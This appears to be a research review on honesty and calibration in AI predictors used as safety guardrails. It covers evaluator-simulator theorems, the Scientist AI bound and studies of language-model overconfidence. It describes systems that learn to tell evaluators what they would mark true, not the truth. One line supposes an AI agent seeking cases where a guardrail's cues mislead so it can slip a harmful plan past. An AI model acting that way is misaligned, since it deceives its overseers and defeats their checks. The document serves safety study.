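The developers might try to fix this by asking about sunshine anyway and marking the answers by their own judgment, but that makes matters worse. If they misjudge 15 days out of 100, always by calling a dry, cloudy day sunny, the simulator can earn 100 points while an honest reporter that is always right earns 85. Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that if evaluators make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training is an evaluator simulator. Unpredictable mistakes are less of a problem, because if the developers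 marked 15 answers wrongly at random, honest reporting would still earn as many points on average as any other policy.

A system that states probabilities can go wrong in the same way. An evaluator simulator would state the probability that its evaluators will mark a statement as true. They mark a checkable statement as true exactly when it is true, so on those statements the simulator gives the same probabilities as the honest reporter and has the same Brier score and reliability diagram. On sunshine, the simulator might state 90% where the honest reporter states 20%. Its probabilities would then be badly calibrated about the weather, even though they perfectly predicted how often the evaluators mark such statements as true.

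### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 5.2 deals with the favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It refers to different settings of the environment, such as a hotter country or a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed. It has four conditions:

- The training score rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- That best guess is right in every training setting.
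- It is wrong in at least one setting outside training.
- Training is indifferent between all systems that answer optimally, by the training score, in every training setting. This means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluator simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator. In the training settings, the same answers achieve both. A system that aims only to match the evaluator therefore answers optimally in training, and indifferent training could produce it. In the setting where the evaluator is wrong, that system is wrong too.

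According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even with perfect feedback. This goes further than the theorem, because a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. Training tends to favour some networks over others with the same score, for instance those that compute simpler functions. If developers could show that this tendency always favours honest reporters, behaviour alone would be enough, but nobody has shown that for real networks. The conclusion follows almost immediately once we grant indifference, so disagreement should focus on that condition.

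Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. They assume that the evaluator, unlike the developers in the sunshine example, reasons from a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. Without these assumptions, training could fail in more ways. They prove the theorem only for systems that give a single best guess, but the same ambiguity arises with probabilities, as in the 90% and 20% forecasts of sunshine.

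The theorem does not show how likely an evaluator simulator is. It applies equally to a strategy that produces honest systems 99.9% of the time and to one that produces them 0.1% of the time. One argument that simulators are unlikely is that an honest reporter may be simpler, since it needs only a model of the weather, while a simulator also needs a model of its evaluators. But a system that has learned from human writing already contains a lot of information about how people judge things, so it may need to add very little to model its evaluators.

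It also does not rule out training that uses the system's internals. If developers could read a network's estimate of sunshine from its activations, they could reward answers that match it, and the simulator would no longer score as well as the honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) looks for such knowledge with probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations.

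Friedl and colleagues call their systems agents, but they state in a single sentence that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. They don't examine the Scientist AI's training objective. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the July 2026 paper on the Scientist AI.

### The reply from the Scientist AI's designers

In that paper, Bengio and colleagues treat eliciting latent knowledge as an objection to their design. Part of their reply is that training compares the Predictor with a fixed dataset and prior, and nobody rewards its answers. The objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network must not depend on what happens when people use the answers. Developers who observe an answer's effects can record them only in a new dataset for a later training run. A chatbot trained on human approval is rewarded for telling people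 what they want to hear, but the Predictor would not be.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of this requirement. Some ways of relabelling future events, such as swapping heads and tails for all future coin tosses, leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If such a relabelling turns one Predictor into another, training has to treat the two alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecasts affect the odds. A Predictor that is unchanged by swapping up and down can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because the swap would turn this into a push towards −5. It could still push the number towards 0, which the swap leaves where it is. They accept that the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

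Removing rewards eliminates one way a network could become an evaluator simulator, but the network can still learn how people judge things while learning to explain what they write. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with the Explainer, which brings hidden facts into the training objective. For example, if the dataset records that someone wrote "lovely sunshine today" in a diary, training scores how well the Predictor's probability for "the sun shone" fits the diary, the temperature readings and the rest of the data.

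The score still can't depend on whether the sun shone, because no record shows it. But unlike the weather reporter's score, it does depend on the probability the Predictor gives to sunshine. A Predictor that called the dry, cool day sunny would explain the temperature readings badly, so its loss would be higher.

This is the accuracy argument applied to a single hidden fact, and it has the same weakness. "The sun shone" could come to mean "people would have said that the sun shone". When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) named this kind of drift in meaning in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, and said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings of hidden statements match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. That should catch large shifts in meaning, but ordinary language models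 learned from human writing, so they're a poor standard for telling a fact from what people would say about it.

In the same talk he distinguished withholding from lying. With enough data and computing power, he argued, the system might fail to report some truths, and at worst would report only those that people could have worked out. But people could trust any claim in which it was highly confident. He considers this sufficient for safety, because operators can block any action unless the system is confident that it is safe. An evaluator simulator that was unsure about hidden facts would then be safe, if unhelpful. But the simulator in the weather example is 90% confident of sunshine on a cloudy day, and the argument excludes such cases only by assuming that training gets close enough to the posterior.

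### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The rest of the reply is about harm, and Bengio and colleagues intend it to hold even if the Predictor isn't always honest. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm *H* by more than a set amount, compared with a system that always abstains. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. Theorem 5.26 limits the chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor:

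chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose we sort all the Predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. *C* is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million.

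The limit holds because the network is in some band at every point in training, and the chance that it is dangerous, given its band, is at most *C* × *R*. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher. The limit therefore also applies if developers stop training early.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is that a group of healthy users become severely ill. If this took 100 wrongly approved messages for each of 100 users, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training rewards causing harm.

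This calculation is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, which matters because an evaluator simulator's errors would be far from independent. Suppose that one Predictor in a thousand, in some band, has learned to estimate whether reviewers would call a message harmful instead of whether it is harmful, and that reviewers can't recognise slow manipulation. All 10,000 errors then follow from a single fault, and *R* is at least one in a thousand. This can happen even if the Predictor has no goal. Training on a dataset made up mostly of people's claims might also make the fault more common, which would increase *C*.

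Bengio and colleagues count a systematic misreading that enables the harm as dangerous. They expect such misreadings to be rare because most would conflict with the rest of the data, but they accept that their argument for rarity can fail if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. The misreading "reviewers would call it harmful" might conflict with very little of the data, for the same reason that a Predictor that had learned informed opinion would pass many consistency tests.

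The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could search a narrow band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The safety argument doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also gives little assurance about harms that a single mistake can cause, such as approving a disastrous software patch. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would approve the patch, and approving it is enough to cause the harm, *R* is at least 1%. The argument can also miss hazards to which the posterior assigns too little probability, because danger is defined using the posterior's probabilities.

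Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that a Predictor matching the posterior exactly would be safe over a whole deployment. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so many small risks can accumulate. Twenty answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would all pass a limit of 0.5 per answer. If the increases add up, they would raise a 1% risk to about 7%.

They claim only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge. They still worry about a hidden process in the network that produces coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations or have to make the same kind of coordinated errors, so the bound would cover it and safety wouldn't depend on a full solution.

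### How far the two papers conflict

The theorems are compatible. Friedl and colleagues prove that an honest system isn't guaranteed, while Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous one is improbable. A system that misreported sunshine every day for a year would be dishonest by the first paper's definition but not dangerous by the second's.

They do disagree about whether the impossibility theorem applies to the Scientist AI, and in theory Bengio and colleagues have the better case. The theorem requires that training not favor one system over another when both do equally well on what the developers can observe. The Scientist AI's objective does favor some of these systems over others, because a Predictor that matched the posterior on temperature but matched popular opinion on sunshine would have a higher loss than one that matched the posterior on both.

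But treating "the sun shone" as "people would say that the sun shone" might raise the loss too little to distinguish from the errors that remain when training stops. In practice, training would then favor neither reading, and the worry raised by Friedl and colleagues would apply again. Only experiments could show how large the difference in loss is. The bound on dangerous Predictors helps little here, because it limits coordinated harm, not the error in any single probability.

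The impossibility theorem fits existing language models much better than it fits the full Predictor. Developers often tune these models on people's ratings, including ratings of answers the raters can't check, and raters make predictable mistakes. The conditions of Theorem 5.1 may then also hold, which would make an evaluator simulator the best-scoring outcome and not just a possible one. The short-term plan to turn language models into guardrails is therefore more exposed to this problem than the full Predictor is.

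Researchers who want to distinguish an honest reporter from an evaluator simulator by its answers need questions that the evaluators would get wrong and whose true answers someone else knows. For the weather reporter, they could run a sunshine recorder for a month, keep its readings out of training, and compare them with the system's answers on dry, cloudy days. Hidden motives are harder to check because no instrument records them. Researchers would need cases where the motive came to light later and the evidence available at the time would have misled the evaluators.

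## How confidence drifts from accuracy as questions get harder

A predictor can do worse on unchecked questions just because they are harder, even if it has no tendency to please its evaluators. People check what is easy to check, and there is often little evidence either way on questions about motives or averted accidents. Psychologists have studied for decades how confidence changes with difficulty, and researchers have recently run similar tests on language models.

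In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants. They then say how likely it is that they chose correctly, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. In an influential 1977 study of this kind by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, subjects were 72.4% confident on average on one series of questions and got 63.8% right. They were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

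In the typical results summarised by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people were right about 60% of the time when they were 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident. When they claimed to be certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to bet money on these claims. A guardrail with the same overconfidence would be dangerous. When it was 90% confident that an action was safe, the true chance of harm would be about 25% instead of 10%.

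### Confidence that moves half as far as accuracy

A straight line shows how the effect can arise. Suppose a predictor's average confidence on a set of questions is

confidence = 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy.

As questions get harder, the predictor's confidence falls only half as fast as its accuracy. On easy questions, where it is right 95% of the time, its confidence is 87.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. Confidence and accuracy are equal at 80%. On hard questions, where it is right 40% of the time, its confidence is 60%, which is 20 points too high.

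Confidence can drift from accuracy even when a predictor follows a sensible rule. Suppose the predictor is right on 80% of questions overall and gets only a noisy impression of how hard each one is. If it gives equal weight to the 80% and to the impression, its confidence will move half as far from 80% as its accuracy does. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2015) describes a related mechanism, using a simple Bayesian model in which people who are uncertain of their own ability can show the hard-easy effect.

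The errors can cancel out in a mixed record. Suppose the predictor answers 800 easy questions and 300 hard ones.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 | 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |
| Hard | 300 | 120 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| All | 1,100 | 880 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Even a reliability diagram might not show the problem. Suppose the predictor classifies every easy question as easy, but also classifies 126 of the 300 hard ones as easy. It assigns 87.5% confidence to the questions it classifies as easy and 40% to the others. It correctly answers about 810 of the 926 questions it classifies as easy, which is 87.5%, and about 70 of the 174 it classifies as hard, which is 40%. Both points lie on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. Yet its average confidence on the 300 hard questions is 60%, because it assigns 87.5%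 to 126 of them and 40% to the rest.

This predictor makes the best use of its data, but it would be overconfident by 20 points if the unchecked questions were all hard. Reweighting the checked questions by their true difficulty would reveal that error, but reweighting them by how hard they appear from the predictor's data would not. Even a predictor that matched its posterior exactly could therefore show the hard-easy effect if some hard questions appeared easy from its data.

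### Whether the effect is real

Psychologists disagreed about whether the hard-easy effect reveals a flaw in people's judgment or comes from the way researchers choose questions and analyse answers.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed this drift to the choice of questions. They proposed that people who can't recall an answer rely on a cue. Asked which of two German cities is larger, someone may know only that one has a team in the top football league and the other doesn't. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in the 1988/89 season, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who had learned this from experience would choose that city with 91% confidence and be well calibrated on randomly chosen pairs.

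But quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers. Suppose one picks 100 pairs, and in 40 of them the city without a team is larger. The same person still says 91% but gets 60 right, so the quiz looks hard and the person looks overconfident by 31 points. On this account, people judge their knowledge well when the questions are a representative sample from a class they know. Gigerenzer and his co-authors reported two experiments that supported the theory. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the representative samples were simply easier, so nobody should expect them to produce overconfidence.

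In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu drew attention to random error in people's stated confidence, which varies for reasons unrelated to what they know. Some answers given with 100% confidence reach that level only because of random upward error, so the accuracy of all such answers together is below 100%, even if the underlying beliefs are unbiased. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because extreme measurements tend to be partly due to chance.

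Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identified other ways the effect can arise in unbiased people. The confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so a group that gets half its answers right cannot look underconfident, and a group that gets them all right cannot look overconfident. Random errors in reported confidence at either end of the scale can also only go toward the middle. In earlier simulations, these errors alone turned overconfidence into underconfidence at about 75% accuracy, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had found the crossover.

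Luck in test scores has a similar effect. Suppose four people are all 75% confident and would all get 75% right in the long run. On a short quiz, two of them happen to score 80% and the other two 70%. The low scorers look overconfident by 5 points and the high scorers underconfident by 5 points, although nobody has misjudged anything. Because the same score is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, an unlucky score makes the quiz seem harder and the person look more overconfident.

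Juslin and colleagues then reviewed the studies that used two-answer general-knowledge questions. The hard-easy effect almost disappeared after they controlled for chance variation in the scores and the limits of the confidence scale. They also found that representative and specially selected questions gave different results even after allowing for difficulty, which answers Griffin and Tversky's objection. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the mathematical conditions for the effect and concluded that nearly every kind of judge will show it. The effect is therefore little evidence of any particular fault in a predictor.

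An evaluator still needs to know which explanation is right, because each implies something different about new questions. If the checked questions looked hard only because the predictor was unlucky on them, its overconfidence will disappear on the next set. If its confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, the overconfidence will persist. If the checked questions were unrepresentative, the evaluator should ask who will choose the unchecked ones. An AI agent trying to get a harmful plan past a guardrail would look for cases where the guardrail's usual cues are misleading, much as a quiz writer looks for questions where the obvious answer is wrong.

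### Measuring the effect with life tables

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on six sets of questions. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their planned analysis beforehand. Across all the sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time.

An average gap of 9 points shows little about the effect of difficulty, and ordinary test questions differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. The researchers therefore built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

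The evaluators then calculate the correct probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. Suppose a model predicts that a 25-year-old man will die at 78, and gives a 35% chance of being right to within 5 years. The evaluators add up the chances that he dies at 73, at 74, and so on up to 83. If each of these chances were 3%, the correct probability would be 33% and the model would be overconfident by 2 percentage points. This comparison uses the probability of being right instead of a count of right answers, so luck in the scores can't affect it.

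LifeEval's questions are about imaginary people, so none of them will ever resolve. Evaluators can still score the answers because records of real deaths provide the correct probabilities, but nobody has comparable records of whether AI agents intend to deceive.

When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the correct probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the correct probability was 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is roughly confidence = 0.29 + 0.56 × accuracy. This is close to the invented line above, but the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at 66% accuracy instead of 80%. The limits of the probability scale may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy, since a model whose confidence should be 9.6% has much more room to err upwards than downwards.

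Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence grows with difficulty, and expressed this rate as a slope. They define a question's difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every difficulty, and a slope of 1 means, roughly, that confidence doesn't change as questions get harder. The average slope was 0.168 for five reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and was 80% confident on average, with a 53% chance of being right.

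The difference between the two groups may partly reflect memory. The life tables are public, and some models had probably seen them in training. The researchers had another language model check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, all of them reasoning models. In the answers without any such evidence, the average slopes changed little, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models, but each of these three models had fewer than 50 such answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 are a better test because they had 692 and 483. Their slopes were 0.177 and 0.264, still far below the chat average. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, so the two groups overlap.

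### Hard for one model and easy for another

The study's other question sets show that difficulty depends on who is answering. One has logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and another has reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

| Model | Logic puzzles: accuracy | Logic puzzles: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
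| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the puzzles and underconfident by 14 points on the reading questions. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on both sets. An evaluator who only read the puzzles could not have predicted whether a given model would be overconfident or underconfident.

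The accuracy at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence also varied. On true-or-false trivia questions, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and 93% confident, so it was overconfident at an accuracy well above the LifeEval crossing point. We can therefore expect models to be overconfident on questions that are clearly hard for them, but on questions of middling difficulty they could be overconfident or underconfident.

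A sixth set, HaluEval, most closely resembles a guardrail's job of judging a proposal that another system wrote. Each item contains a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and the model states the probability that the answer is correct. About half the answers were wrong by design. o3 gave an average probability of 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96%, although it had done fairly well on LifeEval. The prompt told the models that the answers were their own, which may have raised their confidence.

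*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in older models. It tested three models on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o answered 95% of high-school biology questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of about 0.03. In expert chemistry it answered 35% correctly, with a calibration error of about 0.49. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does.

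Xu and her co-authors also asked the models how many of ten questions they could answer, separately from asking for the answers. This cut GPT-4o's ECE in expert chemistry to 0.16, but it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE in college biology from a nearly calibrated 0.04 to 0.17. Lowering a model's confidence on all questions reduces its calibration error on hard ones but can increase it on easy ones.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) varied the difficulty of questions without changing their subject. It tested models on 4,326 short factual questions, first without answer options and then with four to choose from. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037. If GPT-4o was overconfident at nearly every level of confidence without the options, its average confidence was about 80%. With the options, its average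 confidence was at most 77%. Its accuracy therefore doubled while its confidence probably stayed about the same or fell slightly. If so, GPT-4o was well calibrated on the easier version largely because its accuracy had risen to match its usual confidence.

### Newer models and other self-assessments

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks divided into standard and hard. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with its ability, the effort the task needed, its understanding and three emotional qualities such as pleasantness. Larger models gave better-calibrated confidence ratings on standard tasks, but on hard tasks even their confidence ratings were much worse calibrated than their effort ratings.

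The researchers also measured how well each rating separates right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a better rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. On hard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 percentage points for the commercial models and 8.9 points for the open-source ones. The best rating was usually effort or ability. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better on recalling facts.

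Effort ratings could help a system decide when to abstain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of the hard tasks right when it had to answer all of them. When it could skip tasks after considering its confidence, it got 35.2% of the remaining ones right, and when it considered the effort needed instead, it got 39.4%. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.0% after considering effort. The calibration result needs more caution because an effort rating of 7 out of 10 is not a probability. The researchers had to convert the ratings before comparing them with accuracy, and a different conversion could give a different amount of error.

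A model might also rate a question's difficulty before trying to answer it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked 38 models to do this for 60 graduate-level economics problems, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.185 with accuracy, where −1 would mean they tracked it perfectly. The models could pick out the very hard problems but barely rank the others. They got about 67% right on the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 68% on the next quarter, 59% on the third and 38% on the hardest.

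Akimitsu then added a short irrelevant passage to each problem. This lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems slightly easier than the originals, by 0.18 points out of 10. That difference could be chance (*p* = 0.071), but the models certainly didn't raise their difficulty ratings enough to match the drop in accuracy. The altered problems resemble the 126 hard questions in the earlier example that looked easy to the predictor. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the problems the models had rated easiest, compared with 6 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this gap arose because in 42% of the hardest-rated cases the model had never solved the original problem, so its accuracy couldn't fall.

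### Hard questions and uncheckable questions

If the unchecked questions are much harder for a predictor than the checked ones, an evaluator should expect its probabilities on them to be too extreme. A predicted 2% chance of harm is likely to be too low, and a predicted 95% chance is likely to be too high. The size of the correction is much harder to predict. Suppose a model is calibrated on the checked questions and its accuracy is 30 points lower on the unchecked ones. If the LifeEval slopes applied, the average reasoning model would be overconfident by about 5 points on the unchecked questions, and the average chat model by about 22. Nobody has shown that slopes from life tables carry over to other subjects, and Michael and his co-authors warn that LifeEval may be unusual. Training can also reduce a model's slope, so the figure for one model may not apply to its successor.

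In most of these studies, researchers know that a set of questions is hard because the model got many of them wrong, and they can't find that out for questions without answers. Other ways to judge difficulty are unreliable, since human judgments would have been misleading about the logic puzzles and the models' own ratings were poor in the economics study. LifeEval avoids this problem only because researchers can tell from the life tables how hard each question is.

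Whether a question is hard is also separate from whether anyone can check the answer. It is easy to answer whether Julius Caesar sneezed as a child, though nobody can check. Nobody can predict the last digit of a share's closing price next Friday, even though it will be easy to look up afterwards. If many uncheckable questions are easy for a predictor, it may be underconfident on them, and moving its probabilities towards 50% would make them worse. The type of question may also matter more than its difficulty. Bhattacharyya and her co-authors found that a model's failures were harder to predict on subjective tasks than on tasks with one objectively correct answer. Difficulty made no significant difference to how predictable the failures were, except when they looked at reasoning tasks alone.

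An evaluator simulator's errors aren't caused by question difficulty, so correcting for difficulty wouldn't remove them. If the simulator gives a 90% chance of sunshine on the cloudy day, moving that forecast halfway to 50% gives 70%, which is still far from the honest reporter's 20%.

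## Experiments that train on checkable questions and test on others

Researchers can study this problem on a small scale by withholding answers. They train or adjust a model on one set of questions, such as easy ones or ones about mathematics, then use the withheld answers to a second set to measure the model's accuracy and calibration there. The gap between its results on the two sets shows how much reliability it loses on questions it wasn't trained on.

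These experiments can refute the hypothesis that a predictor is reliable only on questions like those its developers marked in training, because nobody marked the test questions during training. But a predictor might also be reliable on everything people can check, marked or not, and unreliable on the rest. Good results can't count against that hypothesis, because every test question has an answer key.

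Results showing that calibration fails to transfer are more useful to an evaluator than results showing that it does. If calibration doesn't transfer between mathematics and trivia, which both have clear answers, there is little reason to expect it to transfer to questions about hidden motives.

Another limitation is that these experiments withhold answers only from fine-tuning, a much smaller stage of training that comes after the model has been trained to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining). The answer to a trivia question may well have appeared in the pretraining text, but no text contains the answer to whether a blocked action would have done harm.

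### Accuracy on harder questions

The early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues studied easy-to-hard generalization by training language models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. They compared the gain with that from training directly on hard questions. For example, if a model gets 50% of the hard questions right before training, 62% after training on easy questions and 65% after training on hard ones, then training on easy questions gives 12 of the 15 points, or 80% of the benefit. In most of their tests, this share was between 70% and 100%. One explanation is that the models already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly taught them what sort of answer to give.

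In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran a harder test by training a large model on a smaller model's answers, mistakes included. The small model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. The larger model consistently beat its supervisor, so it hadn't just copied the mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level after training on answers from a GPT-2-level model, provided that the training also encouraged it to be confident when it disagreed with the supervisor. The results were much weaker when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer.

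Burns and colleagues warned that a future model might copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes, because pretraining text is full of human judgments. A model that copied these judgments, mistakes included, would be an evaluator simulator.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer when they measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues had mostly used human measures such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues calculated difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six question sets, using the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives every question a difficulty β and every test-taker (here, a language model) an ability θ, and sets the chance of a right answer at

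1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if its ability is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower. The calculation finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

The researchers sorted each set by difficulty and cut it into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its results with those of the same model before fine-tuning. They did this for every group and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

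The gains were largest on groups next to the training group and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in many subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly from the sixth group upwards. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models and almost absent for the Llama models.

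These results don't show that training always fails to transfer to hard questions. A tenth of the smallest set is only about 76 questions, which may be too few to learn much from. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training changed almost nothing, however far the test questions were from the training questions. The published comparisons leave out the group that each model trained on, so they don't show whether a model that failed to transfer a skill had learned one.

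The difficulty measure probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier work. Difficulty for people was only weakly related to difficulty for the models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the number of steps in the solution had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for the models. The strongest correlation on any set was 0.56, for answer length on MATH. A group of questions that looks hard to people can therefore include many that are easy for a model, and training on easy questions will then seem to transfer to hard ones.

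### Rewarding calibrated confidence

For a guardrail, good probabilities matter more than right answers, and developers can train a model directly to give such probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each question, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the checker scores only correctness, calibration may get worse. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics this way. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.419 to 0.609.

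The remedy is to add a proper scoring rule to the reward. A method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each attempt

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c* is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. The first *z* keeps the model trying to answer well. Without it, a model could earn the highest reward by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them.

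Calculating this reward requires the true answer, so a model can't receive it on uncheckable questions, and any improvement on them must transfer from training on checkable ones.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic rule instead. A right answer given with confidence *c* earns log *c* and a wrong one earns log(1 − *c*), so a wrong answer scores about −0.7 at 50% confidence and −2.3 at 90%. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, keeping its answers fixed and training only its confidence. On new trivia questions, the model's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its accuracy stayed at 63%.

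The researchers then tested the model on two subjects it hadn't trained on. Training lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, its ECE was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The trained model must have been underconfident on at least some of the common-sense questions, although the training was meant to fix overconfidence. It got 71.6% of those questions right and had a calibration error of 29.3%. If all of that error had been overconfidence, its average confidence would have been 71.6% + 29.3%, which is more than 100%. The untrained model's error could have been entirely overconfidence.

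### From mathematics to other subjects

Finlay and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and asked it for two probabilities in each attempt. The model stated the first before reasoning, and the reward compared it with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeeded. It stated the second after answering, and the reward compared it with whether that answer was right. If five of eight attempts succeed, the target for the first probability is 62.5% in all eight, while the target for the second is 100% in the five successful attempts and 0% in the other three.

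The table shows the results for the second probability in the 7-billion-parameter model. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
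| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

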